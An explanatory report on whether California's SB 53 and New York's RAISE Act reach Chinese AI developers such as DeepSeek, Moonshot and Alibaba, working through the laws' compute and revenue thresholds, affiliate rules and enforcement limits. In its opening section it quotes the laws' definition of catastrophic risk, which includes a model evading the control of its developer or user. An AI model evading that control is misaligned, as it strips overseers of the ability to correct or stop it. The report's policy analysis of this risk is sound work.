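# Do California's and New York's frontier AI laws reach Chinese model developers?

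## The two laws and the question of Chinese developers

California and New York each have a law regulating the companies that train the most powerful AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish information about their largest models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and both put heavier duties on developers with large revenues.

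Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define in the same words as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

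Some of the strongest models now come from China, and Americans use them. Neither law has a rule about foreign companies, so whether DeepSeek or Alibaba has to comply depends on the same tests that apply to every developer.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, made outside audits compulsory, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller,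 specialized models might be just as dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounts this history in its analysis of SB 53.

Newsom then commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2025, while the group was working, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said that training R1's base model had cost only about $6 million. In its final report, in June 2025, the group favored transparency and incident reporting but cautioned against thresholds that depend on properties of the developer, because small entities like DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

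SB 53, also Wiener's bill, follows the report's approach to transparency but departs from it on this point. Amendments in early September 2025 raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped a plan for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty. The resulting law places light duties on every developer above the compute threshold and fuller duties on those that also have large revenues.

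The legislature was aware of what this left out. It found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The finding appears at the head of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

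### New York: one bill, two texts

The RAISE Act began as a separate project, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores traced the bill to safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and, in his view, failed to honor in spirit. The bill passed the State Senate on 12 June 2025.

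The June text had features that California's law lacks. Bores explained on a podcast that spring that its threshold for developers was based on total training spending of more than $100 million, not on revenue. It also covered knowledge distillation, which is using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. If the larger model was a frontier model and the distillation cost at least $5 million, the smaller model also counted as a frontier model, however little computing it had taken. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* noted at the time that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using this technique on ChatGPT.

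Under an unusual New York procedure, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill with its sponsors, sign the text that the legislature passed, and leave the legislature to enact the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in its next session. Governor Kathy Hochul used this procedure when she signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm alert, she reportedly signed the June version on the understanding that lawmakers would approve her revisions in the new year.

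New York's amending bill, S 8828, repealed the June article and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new article dropped the spending test and the distillation clause. It became law on 27 March 2026. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), whose president had helped lead California's working group, welcomed the convergence and contrasted it with the patchwork of state laws that some people fear.

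Illinois has since followed with a similar law, SB 315.

### The chain of definitions

Both laws use four definitions to determine which companies they cover, and each definition depends on the one before. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found these definitions identical in the two laws.

1. A foundation model is an AI model with a broad training data set, a design aimed at general output, and the capacity for adaptation to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The models behind general chatbots fit this description. A system that only recommends films does not.
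2. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.
3. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power.
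4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a common controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

The number in the second definition, 10^26, is an amount of training compute. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total count of them. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip that performs a million billion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips running together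 at full speed would take a little under four months.

The statutory meaning of "frontier model" is narrower than the everyday one. The California committee's analysis lists DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as modern frontier models, using the term loosely for the most advanced models of the day. The legal definition depends only on the number of computing operations used to train a model, not on its reputation or test scores.

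None of the definitions that determine who is a frontier developer mentions nationality, place of incorporation or headquarters location. SB 53's list of terms does not define "person". The RAISE Act's definition covers individuals, firms, partnerships, companies, corporations and "any other nongovernmental organization", wherever they are. A company in Beijing that trains a large enough model is a frontier developer on the same terms as one in San Francisco.

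New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This condition concerns the model's location rather than the company's. California's SB 53 has no such clause, and Gluck notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint beyond California's borders.

The definitions may also change. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the last three. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered, which is hard to do for any company that does not publish its training compute.

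### The Chinese developers

Three of the companies are large internet groups that develop AI models alongside other businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seed models behind it. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.

The other four are younger companies that mainly build AI. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous with its R1 model. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also in Beijing and formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM series. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language models as well as video and speech systems.

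Most of these companies have released at least some of their models with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models. Or it can publish them so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. People in New York can therefore use an open-weight model from China every day even if its developer has no office, server or paying customer there.

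These models are close behind American ones. As early as April 2025, a fellow at the R Street Institute think tank told a House subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek that China had caught up (Thierer, 2025). If the abilities that worry legislators appear first in an American model, a Chinese model may have them soon after.

### The political dispute

China comes up in almost every argument about state AI laws. The broadest objection is that if fifty states each write their own rules, American developers will slow down and Chinese developers will win the race. Nathan Labenz put this to Bores in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution in which Bores explained his bill. Bores agreed that a federal law would be better and said he would welcome one, but he thought the objection was weak while Congress was doing nothing and no state had yet passed a law that could conflict.

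A narrower complaint is that the laws in practice bind American companies but not their Chinese rivals. In *New York's RAISE Act*, published in January 2026, John Eden, a lawyer at the New York firm BurgherGray, wrote that the act's language is broad enough in theory to cover Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Baidu, but that the state's attorney general has no practical way to compel compliance, obtain records or enforce penalties if a developer has no presence in the United States (Eden, 2026). He saw "serious cause for concern" that the act would burden domestic developers and leave foreign ones untouched. Eden was writing before the March rewrite, and some of his criticism concerns the distillation clause, which is no longer in the act, but the territorial language he had in mind remains.

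A few months earlier, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet had told the committee that SB 53 should be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. The three groups, which opposed the bill unless it was amended, gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model and quoted the governor's working group in support. Their concern was that a company like DeepSeek might fall outside California's law to begin with, whereas Eden's is that New York cannot enforce its law against a Chinese company. Their letter overstated the gap by describing SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, when the lighter tier of duties applies to frontier developers of any size.

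Defenders answer that the laws apply to any developer that meets their tests. In the same interview, Bores said the distillation clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". He thought it would probably not have covered the DeepSeek model then in the news, because the OpenAI model it had supposedly learned from was itself below 10^26 operations. The clause was meant for a later model of the same kind. He wanted to avoid a law that bound only the first movers while overseas companies introduced similar risks. "If you want access to New York markets, this applies to you," he said, and he thought that availability through an app store, an employee or any business presence in the state would be enough for jurisdiction.

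That is the clearest statement any of the sponsors made about Chinese companies, and he made it about a bill whose DeepSeek clause did not become law. Wiener's statement to the California committee is about innovation and safety in California and does not mention foreign developers. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, came closer to addressing competition when it told the committee that the law would create "a level playing field" by holding all covered models to the same disclosure standard.

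The dispute has since moved into elections and federal policy. Tech Brew (2025) reported in November that the technology industry was targeting Bores, by then a candidate for Congress, over his bill, and named Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC with money from venture capital firms and AI companies. A month later, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

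Who is right about a particular Chinese company depends on several narrower questions. Has it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and could anyone outside the company tell? Did its corporate group's revenue exceed $500 million last year? Does publishing a model's weights online count as deploying it in New York, and does California's law require any connection to the state? What would a covered company have to publish and report? When an American firm hosts or retrains a Chinese model, does that firm take on duties of its own? Could either state bring a Chinese developer before a court and collect a penalty? Would the Constitution or the federal government prevent the state from doing so?

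## The compute test: more than 10^26 operations

The Chinese models with published training figures fall well short of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's largest model took about a tenth of that. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, probably took about a quarter, but that estimate depends on a guess about how much data it was trained on. Too little is public to say whether Alibaba's newest model, or those of ByteDance and Tencent, exceed the threshold.

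### The usual estimate

A developer can count its operations from the records of its own computers. Everyone else multiplies:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

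The word "active" matters because most large Chinese models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The other experts take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token, so they add nothing to the count.

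DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

- 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 5.48 × 10^23
- 6 × 5.48 × 10^23 = 3.3 × 10^24

That is about 3% of the threshold. Using V3's total of 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times the correct figure but still below the threshold. For the larger models of 2026, the same mistake would change the legal answer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro comes out at more than 3 × 10^26 operations if all its parameters are counted, but just under 10^25 if only the active ones are.

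The formula is rough. It covers only the main training run and leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text. Still, the formula agrees well with more careful estimates. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, gives 4 × 10^24 operations for R1, which is V3 plus some further training.

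### The newest Chinese models

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives both numbers used in the formula for the large V4-Pro and the small V4-Flash. Moonshot published both numbers for its previous generation in *Kimi K2* (2025), and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 15 trillion more tokens of training on top of K2. In the table, a dash marks a figure that is undisclosed or unconfirmed.

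| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
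| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | 2.5 × 10^25 if 40 trillion tokens | 25% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 2.4 trillion | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 744 billion | about 40 billion | about 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| ByteDance's newest Seed model | – | – | – | – | – |
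| Tencent's newest Hunyuan model | – | – | – | – | – |

Kimi K3 is the most interesting case, because it is the largest model here and half of the sum is missing. The model card gives no token count. Nor does Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a detailed walk through the technical report, which adds that Moonshot kept its training data to itself. The 40 trillion in the table is an assumption, somewhat above what DeepSeek used for V4. With that much data, K3 would have crossed the threshold only if it had about 417 billion active parameters, four times as many as it has:

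10^26 ÷ (6 × 40 trillion) ≈ 417 billion

With its actual 104 billion, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro had. Training on long texts would not make up the difference. Neurohive reports that Moonshot confined the compute-heavy million-token passages to a small part of training, and that three quarters of the attention layers use a lighter method whose compute per token does not grow with the length of the text. K3 is very probably below the threshold. If Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, K3.1 Pro's total includes K3's compute plus whatever the new training added, which puts it closer to the threshold.

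Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max-Preview three days after K3. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's total parameters as 2.4 trillion. If Alibaba activates the same share of parameters as Moonshot does, a little under 4%, the model has about 89 billion active parameters and would need almost 190 trillion training tokens to exceed 10^26 operations. This is a guess based on a competitor's design. The article's total may also be wrong, since it put K3's active parameters at 50 billion, half the true number.

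The remaining gaps are harder to fill. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists GLM-5.3 among the leading Chinese models, but Z.ai's last model with usable numbers is two versions older. Epoch AI guesses in its essay that ByteDance's Doubao Pro, like xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, is inefficient for its size. If so, an estimate of training compute based on test scores is more likely to be too low for ByteDance than for any other Chinese company.

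### Models above the threshold

At least one model had already passed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53, although some published accounts of the law state that no existing model comes near that number. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. It is the largest known training run.

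It may not be the largest there is, because American developers have also become secretive. One of Epoch AI's tables comparing US and Chinese models has no compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and a later table has none for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's earlier *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Chinese models will presumably be among them, and the table gives some idea of when. DeepSeek's training compute tripled in the roughly eighteen months between V3 and V4-Pro. At that pace, the company would reach 10^26 in 2029. Moonshot's compute has grown much faster. If the guess of 40 trillion tokens is right, it increased eightfold in the year between K2 and K3, and a further fourfold increase would take it past 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so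 a Moonshot model released in the second half of 2027 could well meet the laws' definition of a frontier model.

### What the laws count

The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, both interpret California's law as adding the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. A new version number therefore does not reset the count. K2.5's total includes the 3.0 × 10^24 operations used to train K2 as well as its own. K3 has a different architecture and was trained from scratch, so K2's training does not count toward its total. The rule is less clear when one company retrains another's model, which matters mostly for American firms that build on Chinese weights.

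The laws also make no allowance for numerical precision, so an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, even though a modern chip can do the 4-bit operation faster.

**Heavy reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The laws name reinforcement learning, so its compute counts. The attempts presumably count too, since reinforcement learning requires them. Writing out an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six more. At that rate, K3 would reach 10^26 operations after about 90 trillion tokens of attempts, on top of the assumed 40 trillion tokens in its main run.

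According to Neurohive's review, Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes, which are closed-off computers where the model practices tasks, over all of K3's training and evaluation. If the model had filled its million-token context window in every one, the total would be 51 trillion tokens, or about 4.3 × 10^25 operations. Adding the main run brings this to 6.8 × 10^25, still below the threshold. Most attempts must have been far shorter, but this rough estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that needs no sandbox.

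**Specialist models.** DeepSeek and Moonshot no longer apply all their reinforcement learning to the model they release. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single V4 model to imitate them all. Moonshot trained nine specialists for K3. California or New York could argue that this work modified a preceding foundation model, the shared base, and was a step in making the released one. The developer could answer that each specialist is a separate model and that the released model contains none of their weights. The statutes do not make clear which reading is correct. The question makes no difference for V4-Pro, because its specialists would have had to use nine times as much compute as the main run to put the model over 10^26 operations. K3's specialists would have had to use three times as much as its main run, which is less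 implausible.

**Experiments and discarded runs.** A company uses much more computing in total than it uses to train the models it releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two for three companies, using MiniMax's and Z.ai's filings for their Hong Kong stock market listings and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final training runs took 9.6% of research computing budgets at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, other research and models that the companies never released.

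Whether that work counts could decide a case. Denain and Wu convert operations into money using the speed of the Nvidia H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. 10^26 operations cost about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour and a quarter of the chip's top speed, both within their ranges. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Its research program as a whole could therefore have come close to the threshold, though the true number was probably lower because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. The final runs for all of its released models total only about 10^25 operations.

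The better reading is that experiments do not count toward the threshold, because it applies to the computing used to train a particular foundation model, and an experiment on a different, smaller model trains only that one. But if an abandoned run itself used more than 10^26 operations, the abandoned model was a frontier model and the company is a frontier developer, even if it never released anything.

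**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly use one model to generate training data for the next. Neither law mentions the computing this takes. Generating text takes less computing than training, at about two operations per active parameter per token. Generating all 40 trillion tokens of a training set with a model of K3's size would add about 8 × 10^24 operations, or 8% of the threshold. The amount becomes important only if the developer discards most of the output and keeps the best.

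If Moonshot began a training run that it intended to take past 10^26 operations, it would become a frontier developer on the first day, months before anyone could use the model. A company that planned a smaller run would qualify once it decided to extend the run past 10^26 operations. Chip orders and internal plans would show what a company intended, but outsiders don't have them, so intent is hard for them to prove.

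### Distillation and New York's dropped clause

Distillation raises the question of whether a model's compute total should include the compute used to train its teacher. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot and other Chinese companies ran industrial-scale campaigns to collect Claude's answers and train on them. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's figure of more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, the most for any of the three companies Anthropic named.

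Training on another model's answers takes little compute. Epoch AI's essay estimates that MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. Training a model of K3's size on that many tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The benefit can be large. DeepSeek used R1's output to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition and 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 79.8% and 71.5% for R1. The essay concludes, with little confidence, that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

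The two laws do not currently count a teacher model's compute toward its student's total, because a student trained on Claude's answers is not a modified Claude. The same reasoning applies to a company's own teacher model. If ByteDance trained a private model with more than 10^26 operations and released only a small student, the teacher would make ByteDance a frontier developer. But the student would not be a frontier model, so duties that attach to the release of a frontier model would not apply to it.

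The distillation clause in the first text of the RAISE Act would have covered the student model if the distillation cost at least $5 million. New York's law could then have applied to a Chinese model trained with 3% or 10% of the threshold compute.

The clause would have been difficult to use, however. The state would have had to prove both that the distillation happened and that the teacher model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and American developers seldom disclose their training compute. The clause also applied to training a smaller model from a larger one, and Chinese models are no longer obviously smaller. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion parameters, roughly half as many as K3. If that is right,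 Moonshot could have argued that the clause didn't cover K3 even if K3 had learned from Opus. Still, the clause was the only part of either law that dealt with where a model's abilities came from.

### Checking a developer's figure

DeepSeek chose to publish its numbers. When a company doesn't, outsiders can work out some of the figures needed to calculate a model's training compute, but rarely all of them.

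Active parameters are easier to determine than training tokens, at least for open-weight models, because anyone with the published design can add them up. Rots's *Kimi K3* (2026), an independent programmer's reconstruction of the model in code, gives 104.1 billion, against 104.2 billion in Moonshot's technical report. The number of training tokens can't easily be read from the weights, since two copies of the same design would be exactly the same size even if one were trained on 20 trillion tokens and the other on 160 trillion. For a closed model, outsiders have neither number.

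Another way is to look at the hardware. At the speed assumed above, 10^26 operations would take 30,000 H800 chips about five months. A project of that size leaves traces in chip purchases, electricity use and accounts. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had to disclose their computing costs to investors. DeepSeek and Moonshot have made no such filing. Rented data centers abroad and the smuggled chips that Axios reports make an outsider's count of chips even less reliable.

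Test scores are weaker evidence. When Epoch AI compiled its list of models above 10^25 operations, it searched Chinese leaderboards for models that scored as well as ones known to have used that much computing. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it cannot prove a violation, because a company with better methods or a good teacher model can get the same score with less computing.

The remaining evidence has to come from people who have the records. An employee could come forward, or a state could demand the training logs. Both are realistic for a company in San Francisco, but for one in Hangzhou they face the enforcement problem that Eden raised. In practice, a Chinese developer decides for itself whether it is covered, and a false answer would be hard to expose.

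### California's annual review

SB 53 partly provides for this through an annual review by California's Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend new definitions to the legislature but cannot change the threshold.

The statute sets other aims for the review besides outside verification. The definitions should cover models and developers that are actually at the frontier, and they should be simple to apply. A developer should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training begins, whether it will be covered. The department must also consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards.

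These aims conflict, as the case of Chinese models illustrates. Compute is about the best test for a developer that wants to know before training whether it will be covered, since it plans the size of the run, but it is a poor test for an outsider. Anyone could run a test of measured abilities on an open-weight model from China, but the developer could not know the result before training. The instruction to follow the frontier is awkward too. If the department recommended a higher threshold because American training runs have grown, it would put Chinese models further beyond the law's reach even though their abilities are close to those of American ones.

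### The dispute over compute thresholds

The case for counting operations is mostly practical. Developers can estimate the number before they train a model, and it does not depend on which tests a regulator picks. The threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run. Epoch AI's essay concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that cleverness probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much of it.

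Chinese developers are the main evidence on the other side. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026), so the company worked on efficiency instead. According to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If K3 took 2.5 × 10^25 operations, Moonshot would have needed about 6 × 10^25 to get the same result with K2's methods. Each such improvement lets developers train a more capable model while staying under a fixed compute threshold.

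How much this matters depends on how far behind the exempt models are. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. scaling01 estimates that K3 is four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index of general ability, where the average lag since 2023 has been seven months. So the threshold separates the leaders from the followers by only about half a year. Once a developer has published an exempt model's weights, nobody can recall them.

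Cyberattacks are the best-documented example, and the evidence is mixed. Neurohive reports that K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in six software projects and wrote working attacks for 14 of 36 test problems, compared with 8 for GLM-5.2. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk is aimed at abilities like these, and K3 probably used a quarter of the threshold's compute. But when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined K3, it failed to take control of the target system in any of 41 tasks, and they found it behind the leading American models. A defender of the threshold would expect roughly this result, but it is less reassuring if the gap between K3 and those models lasts only months.

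Critics have not agreed on a replacement. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 wanted a test based on a model's risk, which would require measuring its abilities. But developers can train for a known test, and according to Epoch AI's essay, distilled models in particular may do better on benchmarks than in general use. Restoring New York's distillation clause would address one way to gain capability with less compute, without covering ordinary efficiency gains. Lowering the threshold would be the simplest change. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the same threshold in California and New York would probably cover Kimi K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24, would be too close to the threshold to classify with confidence.

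## The revenue test: $500 million across the company group

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each take in $500 million in about two days or less. The younger companies were far below the $500 million threshold in 2025, but some grew so fast in 2026 that they may be above it when New York's law takes effect. DeepSeek is a hard case because, although it earned only about $7 million in 2025, its founder also controls a hedge fund that may have earned more than $700 million.

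The test decides only how heavy a frontier developer's duties are. Below $500 million they are lighter, and neither state's main penalty clause applies.

### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is what a business takes in before subtracting costs, so a company that loses money can still exceed the threshold. Neither law limits the figure to revenue from AI products or American customers. As the laws are written, all revenue from Alibaba's online shops and ByteDance's advertising counts, wherever the buyers are.

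Money from investors is not revenue, so it doesn't count toward the threshold. DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in two funding rounds in 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is over forty times the threshold. Excluding it fits poorly with California's own aim, because the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to keep this definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers, and a company with $23 billion in new capital is well resourced in any ordinary sense. New York's original test, which looked at training costs, would have fit that aim better.

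Both laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer's 2025 revenue determines its tier in 2026. New York's law starts in 2027, so 2026 revenue is the first that counts there. A company can move between tiers every January. Neither law specifies an exchange rate, which could matter for a company that earns yuan and has annual revenue close to $500 million.

Counting affiliates affects only the revenue total, so it puts no duties on an affiliate that has trained no frontier model. Group accounts normally exclude payments between companies in the same group, but neither law specifies whether the revenue total should exclude them too.

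### The figures, company by company

The table leaves aside the compute test. The last two columns show only whether revenue exceeds $500 million.

| Company | Latest full or partial figure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $137 billion, year to March 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance | about $155 billion, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent | $92 billion, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | $27 million, first half of 2025 | No | Probably |
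| MiniMax | $53 million, first nine months of 2025 | No | Close |
| Moonshot | Undisclosed | Almost certainly not | Possible |
| DeepSeek alone | $71 million, January to July 2026 | No | Close |
| DeepSeek with High-Flyer | over $700 million, 2025 (estimate) | Probably | Probably |

The figures for Alibaba and Tencent come from their published accounts. ByteDance is private, so its figure comes from press reports. All three figures are somewhat old, but each company would have to lose more than 99% of its revenue to fall below the threshold. Any of these companies that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a large frontier developer.

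Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to their prospectuses, Z.ai had revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024 and 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025, while MiniMax had $31 million in 2024 and $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. Neither could have reached $500 million by the end of 2025.

Both companies have grown very quickly since then. In September 2026, 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* put Z.ai's annualized revenue at $1.8 billion and MiniMax's at $800 million in August, up from $150 million in February. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, usually by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. It measures the current rate of revenue, whereas the test in the laws uses total revenue from January to December.

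The difference hardly matters for Z.ai. At $1.8 billion a year, it would take in $450 million in the last three months of 2026, so it would need only $50 million from the first nine to reach $500 million. MiniMax is much closer to the threshold. If its revenue grew by the same percentage every month from February to August and then stopped growing, its 2026 revenue would be about $510 million.

Both companies will publish their 2026 results by the end of March 2027, but their legal position changes on 1 January. For up to three months, outsiders will have to guess which tier the companies are in, though the companies themselves will have a good idea.

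Moonshot publishes no accounts. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (July 2026) reported that the company was planning a Hong Kong listing within six months and finalizing a funding round that valued it at more than $30 billion. Valuation is a poor guide to revenue, so it gives only a rough range. DeepSeek's investors valued it at about 92 times its annualized revenue. Z.ai's market value in June was about 53 times the annualized revenue it reported later. The same ratios would put Moonshot's revenue between $330 million and $570 million a year.

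Moonshot's 2026 revenue could therefore put it above the $500 million threshold for 2027. It would have needed to average about $42 million a month in 2026, with a strong autumn after the release of Kimi K3 making up for a weaker spring. Its prospectus should show whether it did.

### What control means

Neither law defines control, although the definition of an affiliate depends on it. Other laws supply several meanings.

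American securities regulation defines control most broadly, as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or other means. California's consumer privacy law is more specific, requiring more than half of the votes, power over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence over management. New York's insurance law presumes control once someone holds 10% of the voting securities, though the holder can rebut the presumption.

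New York's new AI office could adopt a presumption like the 10% rule. The RAISE Act places the office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already applies that rule in enforcing the state's insurance law. The amended act, as the New York State Senate published it, lets the office write rules to implement the law. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over this definition, so a court there would have to choose a meaning when a case arose.

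All of these versions define control as power over a company, not a share of its profits. The two usually go together, but DeepSeek's investors have accepted an arrangement that separates them almost completely.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek's own revenue was very small until recently. It took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (2026). That puts its 2025 revenue at about $7 million. Nearly all revenue comes from developers who pay to use the models through DeepSeek's servers. The chatbot is free and carries no advertising.

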